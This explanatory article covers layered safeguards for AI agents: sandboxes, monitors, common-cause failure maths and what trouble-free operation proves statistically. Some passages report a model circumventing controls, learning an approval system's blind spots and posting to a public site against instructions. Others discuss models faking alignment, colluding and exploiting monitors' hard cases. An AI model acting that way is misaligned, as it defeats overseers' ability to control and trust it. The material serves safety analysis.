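# Layered safeguards and learning from operation in advanced AI

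## What layered safeguards and learning in use are meant to achieve

Defence in depth means protecting against a harm with several safeguards, so that one can fail without the harm occurring. Nuclear power stations and most other industries where an accident can kill many people depend on it, and several developers of advanced AI have adopted both the practice and the name. They combine it with learning in use, which means putting a system to work, often on a small scale at first, watching what it does and correcting what goes wrong. They hope the combination will reveal unforeseen failures before they cause serious harm.

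### The layers around a single task

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that takes actions with tools over many steps, to fix a fault in its billing software. The agent will open files, edit them, run tests and perhaps download a missing component, working for an hour or more without anyone approving each step. It could delete customer records while tidying up, copy private data outside the company, or obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in one of the files. Each safeguard that could prevent such an action from causing real damage is a layer.

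Developers carry out safety training before the agent is given any task. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge the method effective at teaching good behaviour, but warn that pushing too hard for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic. Developers also attack their own models and train them to resist. This helps mainly with attacks someone has already thought of, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it.

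Filters are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs. In the billing job, one might catch the attacker's hidden instruction and another might block a message full of card numbers. Filters prevent a good deal of accidental harm and misuse, but they are less effective against determined attackers. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

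Access limits determine what the agent is able to do, whatever it tries. The main one is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent, determines which files the agent can change and whether its commands can reach the network. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask; OpenAI calls the pair "two layers that work together". These requests go to the user by default, but OpenAI also lets users send eligible ones to a reviewer agent, turn the prompts off, or run Codex without a sandbox. The strength of this layer therefore depends on a setting that an engineer can change. An engineer in a hurry may be tempted to loosen it because strict limits also block useful work. For example, an agent kept out of the live billing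 database to prevent damage cannot repair it either.

The next safeguard is a monitor, a program (usually another AI model) that reads the agent's trajectory, the full record of the run, and flags dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. If the developer keeps the chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, the trajectory includes that too. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a monitor that reviews OpenAI's own coding agents after their sessions end and passes suspicious cases to people. This kind of monitor can reveal that the agent deleted the records, but it cannot stop the deletion. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer design that follows the trajectory while the agent works and can pause the session.

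Pausing makes both missed dangers and false alarms serious mistakes. A layer's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks. For a given monitor, a stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate. OpenAI started with a deliberately cautious setting and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

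Somebody then has to respond by stopping the agent, restoring the records from a backup, withdrawing its credentials and finding out what happened. OpenAI (2026) says security teams need records that explain an agent's behaviour. People are a fallible layer too. Bengio and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system more than it deserves, and note that some decisions come too fast for a person to make.

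### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of layered safeguards comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that represent weaknesses and keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard pass through them all. Ten years earlier, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) had described each of the many factors behind a disaster as "necessary but singly insufficient".

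The model originated in reactor safety. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces its first version to a 1987 sketch in which the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later suggested the cheese. Some of Wreathall's planes represented equipment, and others represented senior managers, maintenance departments and training. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) likewise counts procedures, certification and work rules among the defences of a complex system. In the billing example, then, both the sandbox and the company's rule about who can switch it off count as safeguards.

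Reason gave two explanations for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as an engineer who disables the sandbox to meet a deadline. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. For example, somebody may have set up the logging system long ago to cut off long records, so the monitor never receives the end of a long run and nobody knows. Reason thought the distinction mattered for prevention because active failures are hard to foresee in detail, while an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before an accident.

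A failure mode is a condition under which a safeguard has a real chance of failing. Dung and Mai (2025) define the term similarly for AI alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A common-cause failure is the failure of several layers from one shared cause. For instance, if the agent and its monitor run on the same underlying model, both may overlook the same trick. Dung and Mai point out that layers with exactly the same failure modes would protect no better than one of them alone. How much protection remains when layers share only some failure modes is a question for probability theory.

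The Swiss cheese model is simple enough that people interpret it differently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) surveyed 85 people, most of them working in healthcare quality, who said they knew the model well. Of these, 89% agreed that plugging a hole (fixing a weakness in a safeguard) would make the system safer. Only 32% said the same of adding a slice (another safeguard), although the model supports both remedies. The respondents volunteered, so the percentages are rough. Still, it is useful to distinguish the two remedies when a developer describes its safeguards, because a company can add safeguards for years without learning where the weaknesses are.

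The analogy also has a limit that matters more for AI than for hospitals. Perneger describes the holes as opening and closing at random. Unlike a drug mix-up, an attacker looks for them, and a capable agent sometimes does too. OpenAI reports that a model trained for very long tasks kept trying after its environment blocked it, where earlier models had given up, and that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots. Under persistent search, a hole that rarely opens is more dangerous than the analogy suggests.

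### When every part works as designed

Each failure described so far started with a weak layer. Others arise from interactions among parts that each work as designed, which is called emergent complexity here. This idea goes further than the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which centres on several failures that interact in unexpected ways.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a privacy tool that erases login dates after 60 days and an agent that closes any account with no recorded login in the past 90 days. A customer who last logged in 70 days ago should keep the account, but the login date has been erased, so the agent closes it. A backup program overwrites the previous copy of the database each night, so by the time the customer complains, the account is gone from the backup too. All three programs did what their designers specified, and each would pass if tested separately.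 A monitor that checked the agent's actions against its instructions would not flag the closure.

OpenAI encountered a related problem in 2026 with its long-running model. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's agent was deliberately working around a control, whereas nothing in the account example was trying to evade one, but in both cases the approval rules were applied to actions one at a time. Such failures are the best reason to watch a system in operation, because they may not exist until the parts run together.

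### Two claims, and what learning in use requires

The strategy rests on two claims. The first is that layered safeguards stop a single failure from causing harm, and the second is that operation reveals failures in time to correct them. Either could be true without the other. A sandbox might block a dangerous action every day for a year, but if nobody looks at its records, the company learns nothing about the defect in the agent's training. A company with only one safeguard might study every failure carefully and improve quickly, but its customers would face some risk in the meantime.

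When the strategy works well, the layers of safeguards also supply the lessons. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Reason included near misses and "free lessons" in the material an organisation needs if it is to know where the limits of safe operation are before it crosses them. The most useful lessons come from precursors, which are smaller events that share causes with a later serious one.

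For learning in use to prevent serious harm, four conditions have to hold:

1. The failure shows itself in a mild form first.
2. Someone notices.
3. The organisation acts before the serious form arrives.
4. The correction still works on the next system.

A serious problem will not necessarily appear in a mild form first. An agent that misbehaves only when it has access to something valuable may show no sign of this during months of minor work, and its first visible failure could be a serious one.

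Mild failures are hard to notice because they often leave nothing broken. Noticing them takes records that somebody reads and staff who report what they see. James Reason argued that people report only where they trust the organisation to separate blameless mistakes from blameworthy ones, and that the lack of such a reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster.

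Acting in time depends partly on companies' willingness to do so, since Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. It also depends on whether a correction can reach the system. A developer can update or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and use to run the model.

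A repair that suits one model's behavior may not work for its successor. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* likewise describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

OpenAI's experience with the long-running model illustrates this sequence. The company first allowed only limited use of the model inside the company. The model then behaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured, in one case posting results to a public website when its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the observed failures, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and added the monitor that can pause a session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.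 It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

By OpenAI's account, a mild failure came first, staff noticed it, and the company acted. OpenAI withdrew the public post quickly, but other people had already seen it and used the method. This did no damage because the method was only a technique for training small language models. If the post had contained confidential data, the same delay would have been long enough to cause serious harm. A few weeks without incident with one model are also no evidence of how the next will behave.

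### Who has adopted the strategy

OpenAI commits itself to both layered safeguards and learning from use. In its statement of principles, it writes, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy". It says it aims to layer defences so that all of them would have to fail before a safety incident could occur, and it cites aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models. It also describes safety as a science in which developers learn from iterative deployment, releasing successive systems so that they can apply lessons from each to the next.

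Google DeepMind's commitment is narrower, as Dung and Mai describe it. Its 2025 paper on technical AI safety sets out a range of techniques and explicitly appeals to defence in depth in the context of misuse, meaning people using AI to do harm. Dung and Mai think such statements reflect a wider change among researchers, who once tended to look for a single solution to the alignment problem and now more often assume that any one technique will sometimes fail.

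In the 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers "are adopting a strategy known as defence-in-depth", and illustrated it with four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society at large. The 2026 edition compares the approach to fighting infection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. According to that edition, layering mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about risks from the spread of AI through society.

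In that edition, Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence". Much of the protection depends on the layers being independent. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their failure modes.

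## What redundancy is worth when safeguards fail together

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of the dangerous actions an agent attempts, and the developer adds a second monitor that also misses 10%. Together they might miss 1%, or they might miss the full 10%, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. The combined miss rate depends on how often the second monitor misses actions that the first one missed, which can't be worked out from their individual miss rates.

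### The product rule

Let the two layers have miss rates q₁ and q₂. The probability that both miss a dangerous action is q₁ multiplied by the probability that the second misses it given that the first did. If the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the second factor is q₂ and the pair's miss rate is q₁ × q₂. The same step works for any number of layers, so three independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

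Dung and Mai use this rule to show why layering is attractive. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, whereas ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together in only one case in ten billion. But if those ten always fail on the same occasions, the risk is 10%, and the developer would have done better with the single technique.

Even independent layers only protect against dangers they can detect, so a developer who counts layers without checking what each one can detect will overestimate the protection. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of an office assistant, using assumed miss rates. When an attacker types a malicious instruction directly, the model's training misses 40% of attempts, an input filter 30% and an output filter 50%, so 6% get past all three.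 If the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the assistant looks up later, adding the input filter lowers the miss rate only from 80% to 76%. A request for a file that the user has no right to see gets past all three layers every time, and only an access limit on the files stops it.

### One cause that defeats every layer

Reliability engineers have several ways to allow for common-cause failures. The most widely used, according to Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model is deliberately crude: each failure either affects one component alone or affects all of them. For n layers with the same miss rate q, this gives approximately

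P(all miss) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

If three layers each miss 10% of cases and a tenth of those misses are shared, all three miss the same 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). Each layer also misses another 9% independently, and all three do so together only 0.07% of the time. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% given by the product rule. A fourth such layer lowers it to 1.01%, and adding more can't bring it below 1%.

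Removing shared causes lowers the joint miss rate much more. If the developer halves β and keeps three layers, it falls to about 0.59%. Rausand points out that because the model holds each layer's total miss rate fixed, reducing the shared part increases the independent part. The resulting distortion is tiny in this example.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, reaches the same conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN: when safeguards are unlikely to fail independently, even a comparatively unlikely shared cause can account for most of the risk that they all fail together. Sakharov also warns against treating variety as proof of independence. The collider has detectors that measure electrical faults, the position of the beam and the loss of particles, but they may all depend on the same equipment to remove the beam. Similarly,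 an AI developer could run three different monitors but send all their alerts to one engineer, so none of the alerts would be acted on if that engineer were asleep.

To find shared causes of failure, Rausand advises looking for similarities between safeguards, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Two pressure sensors can fail together because dirt blocks the pipe fitting they share, or because someone miscalibrated both. Similarly, two AI monitors can fail together because they read the same incomplete log.

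β is harder to estimate. A checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the answers and the type of component. For American nuclear plants, Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of reported equipment failures. AI safeguards are too new, and change too often, to have a comparable record. The physical similarities that matter for pumps and valves also don't transfer easily to software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) stress the need to identify the attributes of software that make its failures coincide. The 10% used above is therefore only an illustration, and the true figure for a set of AI monitors could be much higher.

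### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together even when they share no parts, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for programs that separate teams write to the same specification.

Let θ be the probability that a separately built layer misses a particular case. It is low for easy cases and high for hard ones. For any one case, two such layers miss independently, so both miss with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, the joint miss rate is the mean of θ², which by the definition of variance is

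P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average miss rate, so the first term is the product rule's prediction. The variance is positive unless every case is equally hard, so separately built layers of this kind do worse together than the product rule predicts.

Suppose θ, the chance that a layer misses a given dangerous case, is 0.02 for the 90% of cases that are easy and 0.82 for the 10% that are hard. An easy case might be a blatant deletion, and a hard one might be damage spread over many innocent-looking steps. Each layer alone misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10% of dangerous cases. Both layers miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The second layer is as good as the first, but it misses 68% of the cases that reach it because most of those cases are hard.

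The table compares the three assumptions for layers that each miss 10%, where any single layer can stop the action.

| Number of layers | All independent | A tenth of misses shared | Difficulty varies as above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 6.76% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.51% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 4.52% |

In the last column, it would take twelve layers to get below the 1% that two independent layers achieve. Unlike the column with a shared cause, this one has no floor, because each layer still has an 18% chance of catching a hard case. A floor appears only if some cases are certain to defeat every layer. The beta-factor model roughly corresponds to 1% of cases being of that kind and the rest being equally difficult.

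The product rule can be wrong even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a program fails on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, but all the failures come from about 1% of inputs. A majority-vote system would need 17 versions of the program to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty varied across inputs because nobody had measured it. Knight and Leveson later observed the effect in 27 separately written programs, which failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of layered AI defences in which most of the correlation between failures disappeared once the researchers grouped cases by difficulty.

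Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding versions can make a voting system worse. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a majority vote among many programs will almost certainly be wrong, while a single program has a 40% chance of being right. A developer who lets several AI judges vote on whether an action is safe faces the same problem, unless one objection is enough to stop the action.

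The formula changes if different cases are hard for the two layers. Their joint miss rate is then the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how much their miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. If both come from the same model family or learned from the same data, the checker tends to accept the flaws that the writer tends to introduce. Buying the checker from another company removes only some of this overlap, because vendors train on much of the same public material. Ghanem says the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together is a hypothesis to test.

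Covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the 1985 result to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, and shows that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Suppose, as before, that each of two layers has a miss rate of 0.82 on a hard tenth of cases and 0.02 on the rest, but that the two layers' hard tenths do not overlap. The pair then misses 0.36% of cases, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently.

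### Do alignment techniques share their weaknesses?

Dung and Mai judged from the research literature whether each of seven alignment techniques is exposed to each of seven general failure modes. They ran no experiments and assigned no probabilities.

Two of the techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback and a variant in which another AI model supplies some or all of the feedback. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering involves finding and altering patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers then train a new model on the combined result.

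The table gives the judgements in Dung and Mai's own summary table.

| Failure mode | Techniques exposed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour learned in training generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
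| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

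Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure modes. They are also cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but a competitive company is unlikely to accept their cost. Debate and representation engineering fall between these two groups and complement each other well, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode they share. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. Combining techniques can also be difficult, because debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and alignment in the same process, whereas companies now mostly add alignment afterwards.

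The analysis helps show where to look for common-cause failures, but it cannot supply a value for β or a covariance. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to a jump in capabilities but fail at very different levels of capability, so that one still works after the other has failed. The paper shows only that companies' conventional methods are exposed to the same conditions. Foom, a science journalism site, overstated this when it reported that the methods "all tend to fail simultaneously" in certain foreseeable situations.

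Some of the judgements are also debatable. For example, Dung and Mai's table treats iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They call the exercise exploratory and do not claim that either list is complete. They also left out monitoring and other safeguards meant to limit harm from a badly aligned model. The comparison therefore excludes most of the layers around an agent, including its sandbox, which has little in common with training on human feedback.

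### The case against adding layers

False alarms add up as layers are added. If each of n layers stops a fraction f of harmless actions, and their false alarms are independent, then together they stop a fraction 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Five layers with a false alarm rate of 1% each stop 4.9% of harmless actions. An agent that needs 50 harmless actions to finish a job would have about a 92% chance of being stopped needlessly at least once.

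The burden on reviewers is worse because dangerous actions are usually rare. If 100 actions in a million are dangerous, the same five layers raise about 49,000 false alarms, or 490 for every dangerous action. Sakharov notes that frequent spurious interventions at an accelerator can obscure genuine faults. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms is likely to dismiss a real one, so automatic layers that raise many false alarms can cause the human reviewers behind them to miss more dangerous actions.

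Layers that fail independently catch more dangerous actions than layers whose errors are correlated, but they also interrupt more harmless ones. Five layers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions would stop only 1% in total if they always flagged the same ones. A developer can reduce the interruptions by requiring two layers to agree before stopping an action. For two independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, this cuts false alarms to 0.01% but raises the miss rate to 19%.

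Added layers also interact. Five layers have 10 possible pairings and ten layers have 45, not counting larger combinations. Each pairing could cause an accident even when every component follows its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also describes this pattern. For example, a privacy filter might remove passwords from an agent's log, so that the monitor reading the log can't detect that the agent has copied them. Or a monitor might pause an agent halfway through moving customer records and leave the database in a worse state than if the job had finished. In other industries, safety devices have helped cause accidents.

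*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) adds two objections. Money and staff spent on a new layer are not available to strengthen an old one, and more components make the defences harder to think about as a whole, which makes a mistake in the argument for their safety more likely. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not treat layering as an alternative to strong barriers, but add a second barrier because even a very good first one can fail. OscarD replied that a limited budget still forces a choice between adding barriers and strengthening existing ones.

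OscarD's strongest point concerns intelligent adversaries. Every joint miss rate above is an average over a mix of cases, and an attacker can change the mix. In the worked example, an attacker who learns to recognise the hard cases will send only those. Two layers then miss 67% of the attacks, and even five miss 37%. A sufficiently capable AI agent could do the same to its own monitors. Against such an opponent, one layer that is very hard to defeat may be worth more than many weak ones.

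### When partly correlated layers still help

An extra layer usually has some value even when its failures are correlated with those of other layers. In the worked example, the second layer still lowers the miss rate from 10% to 6.8%, preventing about a third of the harm that would otherwise get through. For software, *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more.

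A layer that can only block actions improves protection whenever it catches some of what the others miss, but its average miss rate can be a poor guide to how much it helps. Suppose the developer in the worked example already has two layers and is choosing a third. Another layer of the same kind, with a 10% miss rate, would lower the joint miss rate from 6.8% to 5.5%. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions would lower it to 3.4% if its misses were unrelated to how hard the case is for the other two. This is why Dung and Mai prioritize techniques with unusual failure modes, even over more reliable ones.

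The weaker but different layer is often a simple mechanism. A rule that no agent may delete a backup works even if no one recognises a clever argument for deleting it. Ghanem likewise argues that fixed rules, conventional software analysis and mathematical proof can restore independence for the classes of fault they cover. They do not help with other faults, and a proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong.

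The new layer also must not weaken the existing ones. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads an AI checker's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, so it is better for the reviewer to decide first. The new layer must act in time, too. Sakharov observes that even a reliable, independent barrier gives no protection if it acts after damage is unavoidable. This limits what a monitor that reviews finished sessions can add, however much its errors differ from those of other layers.

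How much expense and delay a safeguard justifies depends on what could go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends stronger authorisation with fewer shared failure modes as the potential consequences grow, while allowing for urgency and the harm that delay could do. A third monitor probably wouldn't be worth adding for an agent that corrects spelling in a draft. But if an agent can erase a company's customer records, even a layer that caught a third of the remaining errors could be well worth its false alarms.

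A developer can estimate how much a proposed layer would add by running it on dangerous actions that the existing layers have missed. Testing it on a general sample gives its average performance, which is less useful. Finding enough missed actions is difficult. If two layers were independent and each missed 10%, 1,000 dangerous test actions would leave only about ten for testing a third layer. Developers therefore have to construct most of the dangerous actions themselves, and their tests will leave out the failures they most need to study, which are the ones they have not thought of.

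## How much trouble-free operation can prove

When a developer's safeguards have let nothing serious through, the value of that record as evidence of safety depends on how many runs it covers and how closely future runs will resemble them.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has a fixed probability p of causing a serious failure on each run, and its runs are independent. The probability of no serious failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of a clean record over n runs would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

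If a hypothetical developer has recorded 10 million trajectories with no serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failure is 3 in 10 million. At that rate, about three of the next 10 million trajectories would end in a serious failure. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, and the developer cannot tell which from the record.

This assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If a monitor catches only 80% of them, visible failures occur at a rate of 0.8p, so the bound on p rises to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75 in 10 million. Another 10 million runs could include three or four serious failures, and the first 10 million may already have included one that nobody noticed.

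*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure probability can still produce many failures. Showing that the probability is below that level would take three billion runs without a failure.

### An even chance of the same again

The upper bound is pessimistic. A manager deciding whether to keep an agent in service might instead ask how likely the next period is to be trouble-free too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) answered this question for safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used the Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it based on the operating record.

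Let λ be the failure rate per hour. The chance of running for t₀ hours without failure is e^(−λt₀). If the observer begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, then after t₀ clean hours the probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that distribution gives

P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of continued trouble-free operation is one half. An agent that has had one clean year has an even chance of a second, and a 10% chance that the next nine years will all be clean. For the 10 million clean runs, assuming perfect detection, the same reasoning gives an even chance of at least one serious failure in the next 10 million runs and a one-in-eight chance of three or more.

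Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic. A starting belief that favours low failure rates can raise the chance from 50% to about 71%. But an observer who wants a much stronger conclusion must already have most of that confidence before testing. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. Before any testing, one starting belief that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46% chance of lasting that long.

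A developer might try to justify such confidence by pointing to earlier products. If nothing else is known about a method that has succeeded in all n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, so there is a one-in-seven chance that the sixth product falls short. For conventional software, engineers can also draw confidence from knowing how the program works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that nobody yet understands large AI models in such detail, and that testing them from the outside gives "very low confidence". They recommend adding simpler guards whose behaviour engineers can verify.

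### Why very low failure rates stay out of reach

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour missions. That is about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. A reliable estimate requires more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 contains a similar warning about using statistical testing to demonstrate very high reliability.

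AI developers have an advantage because they can run many copies of a system at once. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten, whereas a million agents running in parallel would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. But if those agents are doing real work, any failure during the test harms customers. Giving them invented tasks in sandboxes should prevent that harm, but the tasks may not resemble real ones.

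Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs much less often than they could process them. If a program receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, testers could complete the required testing in 1.3 years. Agents rarely qualify, because a job that takes an hour in use takes about an hour to test.

Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system that was repaired in this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, so those that remain rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly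 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six programs and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to expose the last fault that had to be removed.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. Learning in use is therefore good at removing frequent failures, but fixing those gives little information about rare ones, which may do just as much damage.

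### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three applies to runs of a single, unchanging system. After a model update, the earlier clean runs are evidence about the previous version. A developer who treats the new version as unknown restarts the count at zero, and after 50,000 clean runs of that version can claim only a failure rate below 60 in a million. Including the older runs requires some reason to think that the update did not make dangerous behaviour more likely, which depends on how far experience with one model carries over to the next.

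A system can also change without getting a new model name. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the standing instructions and other settings around the model. Bloomfield and Rushby consider careful version records a minimum requirement, because without them nobody knows which system the evidence describes.

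The way the system is used has to stay the same too. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. Suppose the developer connects its agent to a payment system for the first time. The 10 million earlier runs contain no payments, so they provide no limit on how often payments will go wrong. If 1% of those runs had involved payments, 100,000 would count as evidence, and the bound for payment runs would be 30 in a million, a hundred times weaker than the bound for all runs. Attackers deliberately change the pattern of use, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts can make catastrophic failures much more common.

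Agents' failures are not independent when thousands of agents exchange messages or edit the same files, because one agent's mistake becomes another's input. Suppose the 10 million trajectories came from 10,000 projects with 1,000 cooperating agents each, and agents on the same project tend to fail together. The number of independent trials is then closer to 10,000, so the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3 projects in 10,000, and each failed project could involve a thousand agents. A record of agents that all worked alone contains no evidence about such group failures.

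The assumption that failures will be detected is the hardest to check. A monitor that catches 80% of known failures might catch none of an unfamiliar kind, in which case no number of clean runs can put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs. Some failures are also discovered late. An agent might leave a flaw in billing software that nobody finds until the following year, so the newest runs in any record are only provisionally clean.

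Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses from GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour and found none. They explicitly assumed that their automated audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times, and that at most ten new types existed. Under these assumptions, they could exclude, with 95% confidence, any new type more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses. A type just below that threshold would still appear nearly 300 times in 10 million responses. Their evidence that the audit can detect new behaviour comes from one fairly common case.

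### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A test can give more information if it records how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on this idea, developed mostly at the AI company Anthropic. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and estimate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by asking for many answers.

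Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. They give each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

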